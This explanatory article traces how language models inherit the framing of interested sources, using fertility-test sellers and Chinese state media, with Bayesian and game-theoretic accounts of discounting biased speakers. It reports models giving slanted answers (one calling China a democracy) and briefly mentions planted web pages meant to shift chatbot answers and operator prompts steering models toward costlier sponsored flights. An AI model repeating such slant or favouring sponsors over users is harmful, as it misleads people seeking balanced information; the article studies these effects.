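# How language models inherit the framing of interested parties who dominate their training text

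## How a writer's interest can reach a model's answer

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting human-written text, most of it collected from the web. On many subjects, the people who write most have a stake in what readers conclude. An interested source, such as a company that sells a medical test or a government that defends a policy, gains money or power if readers accept what it says. It can favour its side through its choice of facts, words and comparisons without saying anything false, a practice known as advocacy framing. A model that has learned from a great deal of this text may repeat the framing in a neutral voice, as if it were the consensus. The best-traced case, a study of state media in *Nature*, concerns governments. The evidence on commercial interests is thinner.

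For example, companies sell a blood test, nicknamed the "egg timer" test, that is meant to tell a woman how fertile she is. It measures anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH), which cells in the ovaries produce. *Websites Selling Direct-to-Consumer Anti-Mullerian Hormone Tests* (Johnson, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) summarizes independent research on the test. The hormone level tracks the number of eggs and helps doctors plan IVF, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular woman will conceive, partly because it doesn't measure egg quality. In a cohort of women aged 30 to 44 with no history of infertility, a low level had no significant association with later infertility. Professional guidance in the United States discourages the test for the general population.

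The web gives a different impression. In March 2022 Johnson and colleagues ran four Google searches and took the top 50 results of each. Of the 200 results, 98 did not discuss the AMH test, 35 discussed it without selling it directly, and 67 came from sites that sold it. Sellers' sites therefore made up about two thirds of the results that dealt with the test. That figure probably overstates their share of everything written about it, because the searches used phrases a shopper would type, such as "Where can I order an AMH test online", and 37 of the 67 results were duplicates. But the 35 results that did not sell the test directly may include pages from fertility clinics, which have an interest of their own.

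Johnson and colleagues then read 27 of the sites selling the test. Twenty said that it assesses fertility or the likelihood of conceiving, nine said that it cannot predict a woman's chances, and some said both. The Australian company Kin Fertility correctly told readers that the test could not give their exact chances of pregnancy, but went on to call it "the best first step in understanding your fertility proactively".

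Suppose a woman asks a chatbot instead and reads that an AMH test can give her useful insight into her fertility and help her plan. A page of search results would have shown a shop's name beside that sentence, but the chatbot's answer shows no name, so she cannot tell whether it rests on cohort studies or on pages from thirty shops. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, warns that in reproductive counselling an accurate but unbalanced chatbot response can still compromise a patient's autonomy. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

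### From the writer to the training text

A writer's financial interest first affects how much they publish. A seller earns something from each reader it persuades, so it has reason to publish the same message many times, whereas a researcher who has shown that a test predicts little has no such reason to keep saying so. Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis*, coded 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests, including AMH. In 68% of the posts, and 84% of those about AMH, the account holder had a clear financial interest, such as a test for sale, a discount code or a paid partnership. When the account holder had such an interest, the odds that a post mentioned any harm were about a quarter as high, and the odds of a promotional tone were six times as high. These are unadjusted associations, and short videos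 make up only a small part of what language models learn from. Still, people with a financial interest wrote most of these posts and tended to leave out much the same things.

A model's training text also depends partly on which sites let developers collect their pages for free. Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, are supposed to obey a file called robots.txt, in which a site lists the crawlers it does not want. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites that had one, 60.0% of the reputable group barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation group. The reputable figure had been 23% in September 2023. The comparison does not include sellers, and a misinformation site may want money, influence or neither. Still, a shop that wants its product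 description everywhere has little reason to block crawlers, unlike a newspaper, which loses something when a machine reads its articles for free.

Developers filter the raw crawl before training on it, which helps. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier to sort 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text by format, then checked what two widely used quality filters would keep.

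| Kind of page | Share of the cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' own news and press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

Filtering reduces the three kinds of page on which organisations openly speak for themselves from 16.6% of the text to 8.1% or 3.7%. These include pages from universities and government agencies as well as businesses. Other pipelines keep more. In the filtered training set that *FLUX* (2026) describes, product pages still make up 14.36% of the corpus, almost as much as knowledge articles.

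The filters' criteria matter more than these totals. FineWeb-Edu scores a page for educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores its resemblance to a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Neither score depends on who profits from the page. A "buy now" page scores badly on both, while a test company's calm explainer on what an AMH level means could score well. The classifier can also miss a page's commercial interest, because it works from the page's address and text. Under its definition, a knowledge article has an objective, neutral style and comes from a moderated platform or reputable publisher. Wettig and colleagues caution that an organisation's "about" page can resemble a knowledge article and yet contain self-promotion. They did not count how many knowledge articles come from interested sources, so the table doesn't show how much advocacy survives in that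 form. FineWeb-Edu also more than doubles the share of text about health, from 6.5% to 14.3%, so whatever advocacy survives on that subject carries more weight.

### From the training text to the answer

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model reads the documents that come through this process piece by piece, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A model scores best when its probabilities match those of the training text. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that this objective can't distinguish what a word means from what is statistically likely, because both affect how often words appear. For example, the word "nurse" means a kind of healthcare worker, but it is only a statistical fact about the present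 that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, and in many settings that fact is an improper basis for a guess. Resnik's position paper is about social stereotypes, but the argument applies with little change to a sentence that is common because thirty companies paid someone to write it.

Pretraining also loses track of sources, because every document adjusts the same parameters and nothing records which document changed which parameter. But some information about the writer remains. For *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas built a toy "encyclopedia" with three equally common types of author. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a second set, and the third believed both, including the contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 of these documents with no author labels. A simple probe of the model's internal state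 halfway through a document could then identify the type of author 98% of the time. So a model can carry a good deal of information about what kind of person is likely to be speaking, even when its output doesn't show this to the reader.

Post-training is everything done after pretraining to shape how the model answers users. It includes fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on selected examples, and usually some training on which of two answers people prefer. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives strong evidence that post-training can change a model's stance. It followed the stances of two small models on topics such as immigration and climate change, and found that fine-tuning largely set them and preference training then moved them little. The same base model ended up with contrasting views on immigration depending on which of two common example sets the researchers used. But the study covered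 contested political topics, and a developer may never write an example about hormone tests. For subjects like that, a hypothesis in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) seems the likelier guide. It holds that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers in the training text, and that the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain. Resnik also argues that training on human feedback leaves the underlying associations in place, though this argument is based on how the models work, not on measurement.

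Post-training reliably gives fragments of shop copy, forum posts and journal abstracts the same even, helpful voice. Many chatbots soften this effect with retrieval, which fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, so the answer can include links. A link gives the reader a name to check, but most of the relevant pages the search found may belong to sellers, as they did with Johnson and colleagues' shopping phrases.

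### A simple mixture model

A short formula captures the core of this. Divide the writers on a question into groups. Let *w* be a group's share of the text and *f* the fraction of its statements that favour the product. Then

P(favourable answer) = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

with one term for each group, and the shares adding up to one. Take an invented case of 1,000 documents about a test. Sellers wrote 700 of them and are favourable in 90%. Independent writers wrote 300 and are favourable in 40%. The model's answer is favourable with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

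If the two groups counted equally, regardless of how much they published, the probability would be 65%. If only the independent writers counted, it would be 40%. Which of these figures is closest to the truth depends on how much weight a seller's claim deserves, and counting documents can't determine that. Under the formula, if the sellers publish another 700 documents of the same kind, the probability rises from 75% to 81%, although nobody has learned anything new about the test. A filter that deleted half of the sellers' original documents and none of the others would only lower it from 75% to 67%. Volume matters only because the groups disagree. If both groups were favourable in 40% of their documents, the probability would stay at 40% however much the sellers published.

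Some experimental evidence supports the idea that models reproduce shares in this way. When Andreas sampled new documents from the toy model, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the type that believed everything, close to the one-third share that each type had in the training data. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned larger models on pairs of conflicting facts and found that they gave the two versions nearly equal probability, for example 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL. Neither experiment involved an interested source.

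The formula leaves out a good deal, including the user's question. Andreas's model inferred the likely author from the words so far and continued as that author, rather than drawing one at random for each new sentence. A real model does something similar, so what matters is each group's share of the writers whose text would plausibly follow the prompt. A user who asks where to order an egg timer test may get an answer drawn from the sellers' text, while one who asks what cohort studies have found may get one drawn from the researchers'. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) similarly holds that a model infers from context which group of speakers it is imitating.

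The formula also treats true and false claims alike. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favour right answers anyway, using small models trained from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the right answer. The largest of the main models put 59.0% there when the errors were random, but 48.8%, no better than copying, when the errors all followed one consistent false rule. There was an exception, in which the right answer was favoured over a false rule of a different design. Sales claims differ from arithmetic, but companies that sell the same product tend to make the same claims for it, which looks more like a consistent rule than like scattered mistakes.

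How a system turns probabilities into words also matters. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will give a favourable answer every time, whether the probability of one is 75% or 65%. Finally, "favourable" is a crude label. Kin Fertility's page has both an accurate disclaimer and a sales line, so it would be hard to score as favourable or unfavourable, and much of what a model might pick up is framing of that sort.

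### Inherited framing, planted text and advertising

A chatbot may recommend a product too warmly for reasons other than inherited framing. For example, someone may have planted pages in the hope that a model would read them and change its answers. Dealing with planted text is largely a security problem. Inherited framing comes from text written to persuade people, often before chatbots existed, and its writers need not have had a model in mind. The distinction will blur as companies write product pages for people and models at once.

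The business that runs the chatbot may also have its own advertising interest. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the operator's prompt to tell models to favour certain airlines. More than half the time, 18 of the 23 models then recommended a sponsored flight almost twice as expensive as the alternative. That bias came from the operator's instructions and would disappear if they were removed, whereas inherited framing, the only one of the three at issue here, is already in the model before an operator writes any instructions.

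## Theory of how far to discount an interested source

Counting documents can't settle how much weight a seller's claim deserves. For that a reader needs two other numbers: how often the seller would make the claim if it were true, and how often if it were false. The first divided by the second is the claim's likelihood ratio. The rule for using it comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

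The odds are the probability that the product is good divided by the probability that it is bad. A ratio of 1 means that the claim is equally likely whether the product is good or bad, so it should not change the odds. Discounting a claim means giving it less weight because of who makes it and why, which here means using a ratio closer to 1 than if someone with nothing to gain had said the same thing. The theory covers any interested source, whether it wants money or power. The worked examples below mostly concern sellers, and their numbers are invented.

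### What one text is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a product is as likely to be good as bad, so the odds that it is good are 1. Suppose also that sellers praise a good product 95% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. One favourable text from a seller then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and raises the reader's belief that the product is good from 50% to 54%.

Suppose that independent reviewers praise a good product 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Their ratio is 4, so a single favourable review raises belief that the product is good to 80%. About eight separate favourable texts from sellers would have the same effect. Sellers praise good products more often than reviewers do, but their praise is weak evidence because they praise bad products nearly as often.

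A seller's criticism, unlike its praise, can be as informative as an independent reviewer's. If a seller criticises a good product 5% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.25, and criticism lowers belief that the product is good from 50% to 20%. Criticism from an independent reviewer, who criticises good products 20% of the time and bad ones 80% of the time, has the same effect. A statement against interest is strong evidence because the motive that explains the seller's praise can't explain the criticism.

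But this works only if the admission hurts the seller. If sellers of good and bad tests alike print a disclaimer like Kin Fertility's, perhaps because a lawyer asked for it, readers learn almost nothing from it about whether the test is good. A seller may also concede a small point to look candid about the large one.

### Ten texts, or one text ten times

Ten favourable texts from sellers multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times, giving odds of about 5.6 to 1, or a belief of 85%. This calculation is right only if the texts are independent, meaning that once the reader knows whether the product is good, one seller's text doesn't help predict the next. When ten sites print the same press release, every later copy is certain to be favourable if the first is, whether or not the product is good. Each later copy therefore has a ratio of 1, and belief should stay at 54%.

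Shared habits are harder to find than exact copies, which are fairly easy to spot. Suppose the reader doesn't know how sellers in this trade behave. In half of all trades, sellers praise everything, and in the other half they praise 90% of good products and 60% of bad ones. The averages are still 95% and 80%, so the first favourable text still raises the reader's belief that the product is good to 54%. Yet ten favourable texts, each written separately, raise it only to 57%, because a trade that praises everything would also produce unanimous praise. More unanimous praise would pull belief back towards 50%.

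A model that repeats views in proportion to their share of its training text does not discount interested sources, so its answers grow more favourable to sellers as sellers publish more. Deleting duplicates would remove repeated copies of a press release, but not the favourable framing that sellers share across separately written texts.

### Claims that nobody can check

The 80% needs some explaining. A shop that profits from every sale would seem to have reason to praise a bad product every time, in which case its praise would be worth nothing. The classic analysis is by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model a sender knows the truth and sends a message, and a receiver who can't check it then chooses an action that affects them both. Sending one message costs no more than sending another, so economists call this "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel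 looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of habits that neither side would want to change alone. They found that the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. If the two sides settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better the more similar their preferences are. (The theorem holds, though Kono and Kandori (2021) had to correct its proof.)

Dean (2017) works through a simple case in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, adapted here to a seller and a buyer. Quality runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, and the seller wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 points too high. The buyer can't keep trusting exact figures from this seller. If the buyer believed them, a seller whose product scores 60 would claim 70. The buyer would learn to subtract 10, and the seller would start claiming 80.

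The seller can still credibly send a coarse message, either "below 30" or "above 30". A buyer who hears the first estimates 15, and one who hears the second estimates 65. A seller whose product scores exactly 30 would like the buyer to think 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so that seller is indifferent between the messages. Sellers below 30 prefer the lower message and those above prefer the higher one, so both tell the truth. If the seller wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, three intervals would be possible. At 25 points or more there is only one, and the message tells the buyer nothing. Even when informative talk is possible, there is always another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores the seller.

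If a shop wants the sale whatever the product is like, its praise carries no information unless false praise has consequences for the shop, such as a fine, a lost reputation or a bad conscience. Kartik (2009) studies this case in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. When there is a limit to how glowing a claim can be, sellers of poorer products still make distinguishable claims, while sellers of better ones cluster at the strongest claims available.

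In more recent theory, a reader can sometimes recover more of the truth. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) models senders who are penalized for departing from a private standard, as when an analyst has to justify a price target with an in-house valuation model. Without that penalty, the model reduces to cheap talk. With even a small one, there can be an equilibrium in which reports are heavily inflated but the receiver comes close to learning the truth, because the receiver knows how senders inflate them and can work backwards. Exaggerated text can therefore be quite informative to a reader who knows what kind of writer produced it, but a reader who doesn't know will take the inflation at face value.

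### Silence and selection

Much advocacy framing consists of carefully chosen facts that are true and checkable. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyses a salesman who earns more the more the buyer buys. The salesman can report or conceal facts about the product but can't misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Milgrom proves that in every sensible equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

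An ideal reader treats a missing fact as bad news because a seller with good news would have shared it. Suppose a test's accuracy is equally likely to be 90%, 70% or 50%, and the seller can publish the figure or stay silent. If buyers took silence to mean the average, 70%, a seller with a 90% test would gain by publishing. Silence would then mean 70% or 50%, an average of 60%, so a seller with a 70% test would publish too. Only a seller with a 50% test would stay silent, so buyers should read silence as 50%.

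The argument assumes, as Milgrom acknowledges, that the buyer can detect when the seller is concealing something. This is a strong assumption, because a reader often doesn't know whether there is anything to conceal. Suppose a seller would publish a favourable trial 90% of the time and an unfavourable one 10% of the time, and that trials always show correctly whether the product works. If the reader knows that the seller ran a trial, silence lowers the reader's belief that the product works from 50% to 10%. If there is only a 30% chance that the seller ran one, silence lowers it to 43%.

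Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, which is closer to someone reading a web page. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable facts, up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact shown.

A reader who ignores this selection can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if everything the source says is true. Suppose a drug is equally likely to help 60% of patients or 30%, and a company's page describes five patients who improved. A reader who assumes that these were the only patients treated should be 97% sure that the drug helps 60%. But if the company treated 30 patients and would have shown five successes whenever it could find them, the reader's confidence should rise only from 50% to 51%, because even a drug that helps 30% would almost always yield at least five successes among 30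 patients.

In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) simulated listeners facing this kind of selective truth-telling. Listeners who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to mislead. Those who allowed for a possible agenda needed more evidence, but by considering what else the speaker could have said, they recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade.

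The same reasoning implies that a favourable fact can sometimes lower belief in the claim it supports, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. If the drug company had room for five successes and showed two, the reader should suspect that there were only two. According to *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), weak evidence should lower belief only when the listener expects the speaker to be trying to persuade and to lead with the strongest evidence available.

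Omissions are a particular problem for a model trained to predict text, because when sellers leave out a fact, the only effect on the training text is that the fact appears less often. An ideal reader would treat the omission of harms from the sponsored posts that Nickel and colleagues coded as either uninformative or a reason for caution, whereas a model that copies frequencies would mention harms less.

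### Reasoning backwards from the advice

So far the likelihood ratios have come from assumed rates of praise. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, derive them from the speaker's motives instead. Their model has three steps. The first describes what the speaker wants:

R(*a*) = λRₗ(*a*) + (1 − λ)Rₛ(*a*)

Here *a* is an action the listener might take, such as buying the product. Rₗ(*a*) is the listener's reward if the listener takes that action, and Rₛ(*a*) is the speaker's. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone who cares only about their own reward to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener's. R(*a*) is the resulting mixture. The second step describes what the speaker is likely to say:

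P(*u*) ∝ exp[β × Σ R(*a*)π(*a* | *u*)]

In this formula, *u* is a possible piece of advice and P(*u*) is the probability that the speaker gives it. π(*a* | *u*) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes advice at face value, would take action *a* after hearing *u*. The sum Σ over all available actions is the reward the speaker can expect from that advice. ∝ means "proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, which turns higher expected rewards into higher probabilities. The speaker nearly always picks the most rewarding advice when β (beta) is large, and picks at random when β is zero.

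In the last step a vigilant listener works backwards from the advice to its likely causes:

P(Rₗ | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | Rₛ, Rₗ, λ) × P(Rₛ) × P(Rₗ) × P(λ)

The left side is what the listener should believe about their own reward after hearing the advice. The first term on the right is the probability, from the second step, that a speaker with particular motives would have given that advice. The other three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's reward, their own reward and the speaker's benevolence. A listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives adds up the results over all the possibilities. This is Bayes' theorem again, and the likelihood ratio depends on the speaker's motives.

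A simple case shows how the pieces interact. An adviser can say "buy" or "don't buy", and a naive listener would obey. Buying is worth 1 to the listener if the product is good and −1 if it is bad, and not buying is worth 0 to everyone. With β set at 2 and even odds to begin with, the advice to buy should leave the listener with these beliefs that the product is good:

| Adviser's benevolence (λ) | No commission | Commission of 1 | Commission of 3 |
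|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 79% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 64% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A perfectly benevolent adviser gives the same advice with or without a commission, while a perfectly selfish adviser's advice is worthless here in either case. For advisers between these extremes, a larger commission makes the advice less informative because the adviser may have given it to earn the commission. Statisticians call this "explaining away". In their own simulations, with three actions to choose from, Oktar and colleagues likewise found that a vigilant listener should ignore a purely self-interested speaker.

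All of this assumes that the adviser's reward doesn't depend on whether the product is good. If it does, the result can reverse. Suppose the selfish adviser in the bottom row earns 1 from a good sale but loses 1 on a bad one because the customer gets a refund. Advice to buy should then raise belief to 88%, as much as if it came from a perfect altruist. A later paper on the model, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, adds a correlation between the adviser's reward and the customer's, and shows that when they rise together, a bigger incentive should increase trust. Its example is a referral bonus that the recommender splits with the new customer. So a reader who is told only that a writer has a financial interest also needs to know whether the writer would still gain if the claim were false.

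Readers often don't know who wrote a text. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* extends its model to this situation by having the listener infer the speaker's bias and the facts together. In the earlier example, suppose sellers write 70% of the texts about a product and reviewers write the rest. An unsigned favourable text should raise the reader's belief from 50% to 59%, and the reader's suspicion that a seller wrote it from 70% to 80%. If the text were signed, it should raise belief to 54% if the author was a seller and 80% if the author was a reviewer. A chatbot's answer loses this distinction when it blends its sources into one voice, and a source tag on a training document is meant to preserve it.

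The vigilance model describes what a reader should do. People come close to it in simple scenarios about credit cards, houses and prescriptions, but discount poorly in some other settings. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the vigilance model as a standard for language models, with mixed results.

### When the interested source knows the most

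A serious objection to discounting interested sources is that they often know the most about the question. A manufacturer has run the trials, seen the complaints and measured the failure rates, and a government may be the only body that holds the records. A source's interest also doesn't make its claims false. A reader who dismisses everything from companies that make medical tests will lose much of what anyone knows about those tests.

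This is a good argument against discarding interested sources, which amounts to giving everything they say a likelihood ratio of 1, but a much weaker one against discounting them, because the ratio reflects a source's expertise as well as its interest. A manufacturer that knows its product well and faces some penalty for false claims might praise a good product 95% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. Its praise would then raise belief that the product is good from 50% to 70%. A blogger with no stake and little knowledge, who praises good products 55% of the time and bad ones 45%, would raise it only to 55%. The interested expert therefore deserves more weight than the disinterested amateur, though less than an equally expert source with nothing to sell. Discarding interested sources also loses the seller's criticisms, which in the first example were as informative as an independent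 reviewer's.

The discount should also vary between claims on the same page. A company that sells a hormone test has little to gain from misstating which hormone it measures, and customers could easily catch the error, but the company could gain a lot by vaguely suggesting that the result will help them plan a family.

Historians have long faced this problem with the boasts of kings. The biblical historian Baruch Halpern proposed reading the annals of the Assyrian ruler Tiglath-Pileser by asking what is the least the king could have done that would let him make each claim. "I conquered Egypt" might mean a raid on a border post in Sinai. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a formal model. For each possible state of affairs, the model lists the claims a speaker could make. A listener who hears a claim then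 rules out every state in which the speaker could not have made it. A reader who applied the rule to Kin Fertility's "best first step" line would accept that AMH tracks the number of eggs, but not the suggestion that it predicts who will conceive.

The rule depends on the claim having some basis in fact. Halpern thought the annals' claims did, because their first audience knew enough to reject an outright invention. A regulator or a well-informed customer can restrain a company's claims in the same way, but nothing comparable restrains an anonymous fake review, which may have no basis in fact.

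The objection is right only about a practical difficulty. The calculation depends on how often sellers praise bad products, and readers rarely know that rate. If sellers praise 80% of bad products, their praise should barely change a reader's opinion, but if they praise only 40%, it should count for a good deal. A reader who learns that the author sells the product knows which rate to ask about, but estimating it requires checking what sellers said about products whose quality later became known.

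## Tracing state media from training text to chatbot answers

The theory describes how far a reader should discount an interested source, but not whether real models have absorbed such a source's framing. To test that, researchers need an interested source whose text they can recognise wherever it appears. Governments, whose interest here is political power rather than sales, are the best example because some have many newspapers print the same words. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies, five of them about China, to follow such text from open training data to commercial chatbots' answers.

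China suits this kind of tracing for two reasons. First, the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sends newspapers scripts to print, and earlier research had identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed one. Second, Chinese shares few tokens with English, so a model answering in Chinese should draw more on Chinese training text than the same model answering in English. Waight and colleagues combined these articles with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved news. They call the combined collection "state-coordinated media".

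### State wording in open training data

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its Chinese portion has about 189 million documents. The researchers counted a document as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in a state-coordinated article. Two assistants checked a sample of document-article pairs just above the threshold for a match. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

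About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The same test on a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles found only about a twelfth as many matches. The match rate was highest on the topics where the state has most to gain. Documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions matched at rates from 3% to 24%, depending on the name, while those that mentioned soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

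Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included sites the researchers labelled as belonging to a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Most matches shared only passages with state articles, often because standard official phrases had spread across the Chinese web. The list of known sites is incomplete, so the true figure may be higher, but a developer who tried to filter out state propaganda by web address would probably miss most of it. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either, since CulturaX's makers had already done that.

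A match shows only that a page shares wording with state media, so a critical article that quotes a long passage from a speech could match too. But the two collections contain only part of what the Chinese state writes, and they don't capture the effect of censorship, which removes criticism from the web. Waight and colleagues therefore think 1.64% is too low.

### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

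Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the second study relied on the models' behaviour. A model trained on many copies of a passage can sometimes complete it almost word for word. Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and a similar number typical of ordinary CulturaX pages. In January 2025 they gave the first ten words of each phrase to five commercial models.

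The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases closely enough to count as memorised, which was at least as high as the rate for the ordinary phrases. One of the state phrases includes "Xi Jinping's Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences".

To check whether such formulas were simply easy to guess, the researchers counted the different ways each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents. Only 6% of the state openings had a single ending, against 44% of the ordinary ones, many of which were website disclaimers, so the state phrases were harder to guess. In a further test, the models reproduced the second half of 37 different three-sentence passages from heavily reprinted scripted articles. That is a tiny fraction of the passages tried, but it suggests that the training text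 included whole articles as well as stock phrases.

This is good evidence that commercial models were trained on state-coordinated text. It is little evidence of the opinions they express, because a model could complete a slogan perfectly and still give a balanced account of the party that coined it.

### Adding state news to a model

Training a commercial model twice, with and without state media, would be the ideal way to measure the effect on opinions, but it would cost far too much. In the third study, Waight and colleagues instead used continued pretraining, which resumes the pretraining of an existing model on a chosen set of documents. They started with Meta's Llama 2 13B, which anyone can download. Its training data contained very little Chinese, and so probably almost no Chinese state media.

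The researchers trained three copies of a language model on different Chinese text. The first copy received scripted news. The second received other articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third received general web pages of similar length from CulturaX, from which the researchers had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media. Each copy trained on 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400.

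None of these versions could hold a conversation yet, so the researchers fine-tuned all of them, along with the original model, on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English. They then asked each model 144 questions about China, in Chinese. For each question, GPT-4o compared each new version's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training before fine-tuning had changed nothing, GPT-4o would have chosen the new version's answer about half the time.

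After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80% of the time. Scripted news had the strongest effect, but all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The comparison with other state-controlled news is the most informative because it holds the language, the newspapers and the broad subject constant. But the topic categories were wide, and the scripted articles may have covered more flattering events within them.

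Two of the questions illustrate what "more favourable" meant in practice. The answers below are paraphrased, and each trained version was trained on 64,000 examples.

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |
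| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese, whose script shares many characters with Chinese, and more weakly to Korean and English. Answers about other countries changed much less. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a later model, and reached the same conclusions.

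This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text, so it gives the clearest evidence of cause. But it probably exaggerates how strongly the same text affects a commercial model. All the added text in the first copy was scripted news, whereas a real training set would mix it with everything else. The added text also came at the end of pretraining, when examples tend to have more influence. The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much.

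Fine-tuning also changes the effect of the state news, which shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. Commercial developers do far more post-training than the researchers did, and may do it in many languages, which could weaken the slant further. An audit could test whether any slant survives in a finished product by putting chosen questions to the model and measuring the slant in its answers.

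### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media has influenced a commercial model, the model's answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 in both languages about leaders, institutions and political systems, for example whether Xi Jinping is a good leader and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated each answer into the other language so that raters could compare the two without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt.

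Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as the more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give. The researchers had registered their plan for this part before running it, so they could not have tried many comparisons and reported only a striking one.

The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more questions and chatbots. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. For both companies, the stronger model had the larger gap. The judge came from the same company as the model under test, but correcting the estimates with labels from human raters changed them little.

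Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but not to Britain or the United States. National pride among Chinese writers could explain favourable answers about China, but it less obviously explains favourable answers about North Korea. The influence of a government's foreign policy fits that result better.

The fifth study used questions from real users instead of the researchers' own. It drew 822 Chinese-language prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models that people had agreed to share in exchange for free use, and another 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between the languages appeared here too, in every model tested. The researchers estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In nearly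 half of those, users asked the chatbot to produce text, such as a school essay or a work document, and in about 30% they asked for information or an opinion. A slant in the model can therefore end up in a student's essay. The study did not measure whether users came to believe what they read.

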